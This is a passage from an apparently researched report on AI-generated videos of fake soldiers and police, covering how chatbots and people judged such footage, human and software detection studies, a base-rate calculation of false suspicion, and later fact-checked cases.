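Grok's two correct answers were about images that had been online for some time, and for the Malaysian bricks it could repeat what fact-checkers had already published. The photographs of sleeping troops were hours old, and almost nothing had been written about them except the Chronicle's report. This probably explains much of the difference in accuracy, although a few examples cannot prove it. If so, the chatbots were least reliable early in a news event, when people had few other ways to check. Linvill told The Hill that Grok sometimes lacks the context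 to answer but is "always going to try to give you an answer, right or wrong".

NPR (2025) sent several chatbots images supposedly from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from the conflict, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude, by contrast, said that it could not authenticate the material, which was less informative but gave users no false origin to repeat.

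These results describe the chatbots of mid-2025 and are a poor guide to newer ones. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, later reported chatbot errors about AI-generated images and wars. Google objected that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

### The liar's dividend

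The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that public awareness of fakes gives to people who dismiss real evidence as fake. As more people learn that AI can produce convincing fake soldiers, it becomes easier to dismiss photographs of real ones. People can do this without explaining how the supposed fake was made, as Loomer did with four unexplained arrows.

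Only the accusation of AI generation fits this definition well. The Afghanistan claim was about recycled footage, a much older problem, and the woman who started it seems to have made an honest mistake. There is also no sign that "Bob" made people doubt the photographs. Both appeared on the same Monday, and none of the critics that reporters quoted mentioned him. General awareness of AI-generated images and the wish to defend Trump are more likely influences.

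Trump's supporters stood to gain because they could treat an embarrassing story as a smear, but the military's confirmation limited the benefit. Linvill told CBS News that it is "also dangerous to assume that everything is fake".

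## How well people can tell, and what later fake soldiers show

Nobody measured how many viewers recognised "Bob" as AI-generated. The best available evidence comes from experiments with other clips. In most of them, people did only somewhat better than chance, and they wrongly suspected many real videos of being AI-generated.

### Two tests with silent clips

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people, none of whom worked with AI, computer graphics or video. Half the clips were real, and the rest came equally from three methods: Veo 3 given text prompts, a model that animated a still picture, and a model that extended real footage beyond the edges of its frame. The clips showed film-like scenes, historical scenes and natural environments. Participants watched without sound, could replay each clip as often as they liked, and labeled each one "real"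 or "AI-generated".

Participants were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the animated stills as AI-generated, 49% of the extended footage and 43% of the Veo 3 clips. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so they were only slightly more likely to suspect a Veo 3 clip than a real one.

In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants recognised 57% of all the AI-generated clips and 64% of the real ones, so they mistook AI for reality more often than the reverse. Across all the clips, these averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that viewers tended to assume clips were synthetic. The conclusion fits the nature scenes better, where participants called about half of the real footage AI-generated.

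The Veo 3 result is based on six clips, which are too few to represent the generator. Designers made several candidates for each clip and kept the best, as a careful hoaxer would.

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as someone making avocado toast or a hurricane seen through a car windscreen. Half the clips were generated with Veo 3, Midjourney or OpenAI's Sora 2. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly and were almost equally accurate on AI-generated and real ones. The researchers had used a pilot test to pick clips of suitable difficulty, so the score partly reflects their choice.

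Before starting, participants predicted on average that they would get 62% right, which was almost exactly their average score. But the weakest quarter expected 59% and scored 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and scored 82%. Participants also overestimated how they ranked against others in the study, by an average of 12.8 percentile points. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* reported that 71% of 1,000 American adults surveyed that same month had at least some confidence that they could recognise AI-generated video.

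After each clip, Xue and colleagues asked participants how certain they were and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends. People whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share. This was true of clips they judged human-made, but they were less willing to share clips they judged AI-generated. If this carries over to "Bob", the viewers most certain that he was real were the most likely to share his videos. However, the finding is a correlation and concerns stated intentions. Asking people to judge a clip's source may also have changed their answers about sharing it.

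### Speakers, crises and sound

Neither experiment focused on current events or on people speaking to a camera. Two other experiments from 2026 were closer in subject to the "Bob" videos and used newer generators.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested viewers on real and AI-generated clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, including casual vlogs. The AI-generated clips came from seven generators, including Veo 3.1, a successor to Veo 3. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI-generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. They identified more of the fakes in two other collections, which consist largely of face swaps and animated talking faces: 74.5% in one and 69.8% in the other.

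This is the closest match to a soldier filming himself, but the researchers excluded real videos with text in the picture and based their prompts on the rest. Their clips would therefore rarely have contained a name tape or a marked police car, the kind of detail that exposed "Bob".

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took real clips of wars, disasters, politics and other public events and had nine video generators, none of them Veo, create new footage from each clip's first frame. Twenty reviewers then judged real and generated clips without sound. Their judgments of generated clips were correct 60.3% of the time, ranging from 75.8% for the easiest generator to detect to 40.7% for the hardest, Seedance 2.0. They also judged real footage to be generated 22.8% of the time. Such doubt makes it easier for people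 to dismiss real footage as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

"Bob" talked, so the silent tests leave out any clues in his voice. Xue and colleagues removed the sound partly because many of their AI-generated clips had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), ten people judged a mixture of real clips and clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, with sound where it was available, and were about 81% accurate. The clips were ASMR videos, close-up recordings of soft sounds such as cutting and tapping, and some of the ten were researchers in video generation. Ordinary viewers would probably be less accurate with a talking soldier, but the result suggests they would do better than the silent tests indicate.

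People can wrongly suspect that a video has been altered even when its sound is intact. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), an experiment that distorted the sound or picture of a video, some participants in every group thought the video was digitally altered, including some who saw the original.

Participants in all these experiments were also told to look for fakery, unlike people scrolling through TikTok. In the eye-tracking study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), 40 people watched real and AI-generated clips, and their gaze patterns did not differ between the two. Errors in the picture apparently did not draw the eye on their own, so someone scrolling past may notice fewer of them than a participant who is searching for them.

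### Detection software

Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it rates a random AI-generated clip as more suspicious than a random real one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Shykula and colleagues ran nine detectors on their clips of speakers. The best scored 69.7%, and the others scored between 44.0% and 63.5%. All nine were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, and they scored 76% to 94% on a newer collection of that kind. Their training transferred poorly to scenes that a generator had made from scratch.

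Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors were similarly weak on crisis footage, with average scores of 44% to 57% depending on the generator. They also imitated the effects of sharing by re-encoding clips, shrinking them, lowering their frame rate and adding a fake news badge. Detectors built on multimodal language models caught 46.0% of the generated clips before this treatment and only 1.4% after it, because they then labeled nearly everything real.

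General-purpose AI models did worse than people on the ASMR clips. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 71% across four generators, compared with 88% for the human judges. Wang and colleagues found that such models relied on visible watermarks and that performance fell by about 30 points when the watermarks were absent.

None of these teams tested Hive, the detector that fact-checkers ran on the photographs of sleeping troops. Hive may do better, but there is more reason to doubt any detector's score when the copy has passed through several platforms.

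### Why most suspicions could be wrong

A viewer who suspects a clip wants to know how likely it is to be AI-generated. That depends on how common such clips are as well as on the viewer's skill:

share of suspected clips that are AI-generated = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of all clips that are AI-generated, *h* is the share of AI-generated clips that viewers suspect, and *f* is the share of real clips that they suspect.

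Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clips are AI-generated. At the rates Sarfraz and colleagues measured for Veo 3 and real clips, viewers would suspect about 22 of the 50 AI-generated clips and 342 of the 950 real ones. Only 6% of the suspected clips would be AI-generated, hardly more than the 5% in the whole collection. The table repeats the calculation with rates from the other tests.

| Test | AI-generated clips suspected | Real clips suspected | Share of suspected clips that would be AI-generated |
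|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 clips only | 43% | 36% | 6% |
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 8% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 24% | 10% |
| Liang and colleagues | 60% | 23% | 12% |

The 5% is an assumption for illustration, and the true share varies between feeds. If half the clips were AI-generated, the figure in the first row would be 54%. The calculation also assumes that people would judge clips in a feed as they did in the experiments. Even so, it shows why it is better to check a suspicious video's provenance than to call it fake on suspicion alone.

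### Fake soldiers and police after "Bob"

In August 2025 the Trump administration deployed the National Guard and federal agents in Washington. The AI-generated clips that followed mostly showed police clearing homeless camps. According to 404 Media's *Real Footage Combined With AI Slop About DC*, some accounts mixed such clips with real footage, often under a voiceover copied from a popular creator. One copy had nearly 200,000 views. The reporter had traced some of the footage to its original sources but still doubted they could confidently identify every AI-generated shot.

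One clip carried a visible Veo watermark, but a reporter had to scroll past many comments thanking Trump and the officers to find any that called it fake. In *As police clear DC homeless encampments, AI videos distort reality*, Ramirez Uribe (2025) examined the same clip and another that its creator had labelled as AI-generated. The labelled clip showed bare trees, although it was midsummer.

The closest successor to "Bob" is a nine-second clip that appeared on TikTok on 8 October 2025, in which a uniformed man who calls himself Sergeant Pepper sprays a shouting protester in the face. Thompson, in *Video Showing "Sergeant Pepper" Spraying A Shouting Protester In The Face*, identified it as a Sora video by its watermark. The same account posted real military videos alongside Sora clips, including one of chubby Texas Guard troops arriving in Chicago and one of Marines being paid in crayons.

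The tone had changed by the following spring, during the war with Iran. Tuquero (2026), in *Does this video show a US soldier crying*, investigated a clip of a weeping American servicewoman that accounts focused on the war had shared on X. Tuquero quotes her as saying that she misses her family but is still serving her country. According to one caption, she also said she did not want the war.

Nine days later, Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, reported on 11 TikTok, Facebook and YouTube accounts that mainly posted AI-generated service members. Their average views ranged from 628 to 466,192, so a few accounts probably drew most of the audience. One soldier keeps crying while he promotes a shop link. A Facebook page led to a site listing maritime jobs, and the site's registered telephone number had previously been linked to fraud. The accounts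 that PolitiFact asked the platforms about became unavailable afterward.

Similar British videos appeared later. In *Fake U.K. Veterans Fighting For Your Attention*, Malashenko found two TikTok accounts with 29 videos each, in which different men recited the same lines about loyalty to Britain and asked viewers to press "Follow". Another account of this kind had previously posted cats. Anyone who opened the account pages could see the repetition without examining individual frames.

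| Clips | Generator | AI label or visible watermark | Reported views | Apparent motive | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington camp clearances, August 2025 | Veo for at least one | Veo watermark on one, AI label on another | 146,000 for the Veo clip; almost 1 million for another | Engagement | Figures passing through each other, illegible signs |
| "Sergeant Pepper", October 2025 | Sora | Moving Sora watermark | Not reported | Not reported; probably humour | Watermark, other clips on the account |
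| Weeping servicewoman, April 2026 | Unknown | None reported | 4.4 million for one X post | Not reported | Changing stars on flag patches, vanishing moles |
| 11 service-member accounts, April 2026 | Veo for some | AI labels on some, Veo watermark on some | 29.6 million in total | Money in some cases | Gibberish names, misplaced rank insignia |
| British veterans, July 2026 | Unknown | AI labels on many originals | Not reported | Followers | Identical scripts, motionless raindrops, wrong flag patches |

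Debunking a clip does not stop it from circulating. In August 2026, Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) examined a video of a sobbing conscript that had been online since 2025. The conscript was probably modelled on a streamer based in Russia. A month later, Full Fact published *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026), whose headline ends with the word "again". A clip's first-week view count can therefore leave out much of its audience.

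### Whether labels change belief

Commenters seemed to think some of the labelled soldiers and the watermarked Washington clip were real, so labels and watermarks do not alert every viewer. The comments do not show how many people they do help, because some viewers may have read the label and scrolled on without commenting. No fact-checker compared reactions to the same clip with and without a label.

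Labelled fakes may also make people warier of real footage. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, one group first watched AI-generated videos that were clearly disclosed as such, while the other watched human-made videos. Both then watched more videos, all human-made. The first group doubted the authenticity of these videos more and was less confident in its own judgments. But the comparison group saw no AI-generated videos, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the videos themselves.

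### Whether the old clues still work

AI-generated videos still get uniforms wrong. Ten months after "Bob", Tuquero found a video of a servicewoman whose uniform had a gibberish name and three full stops in "U.S." Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Saluting Scarred Veteran At Veterans Day Parade Is AI-Generated* (November 2026) pointed out medals that merged into the cloth and drumsticks that disappeared. The weeping servicewoman's errors were harder to spot because a viewer would have to compare the stars on her flag patches from one moment to the next.

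These cases cannot show whether garbled uniforms persist or errors are becoming subtler, because published fact-checks include only the fakes that someone caught. Nobody has the real numbers, but suppose that fact-checkers catch every fake with a visible error and no others, and that 80 of 100 fakes have such an error in the first year and 100 of 1,000 in the second. Fact-checkers would then publish 80 cases in the first year and 100 in the second, all with errors, even though the share of fakes with errors had fallen from 80% to 10%.

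The view counts have a similar weakness. The 29.6 million views come from many videos on 11 accounts that PolitiFact sought out, while the "Bob" figure of about a million is for one clip.

To measure a trend, researchers would need to regularly sample clips that they know are AI-generated from evidence other than appearance, such as an embedded watermark, and count how many contain visible errors. Liang and colleagues knew their clips were AI-generated because they had generated them themselves. Of 16,038 generated clips, 633 (about 4%) passed as real with all five people who reviewed them.
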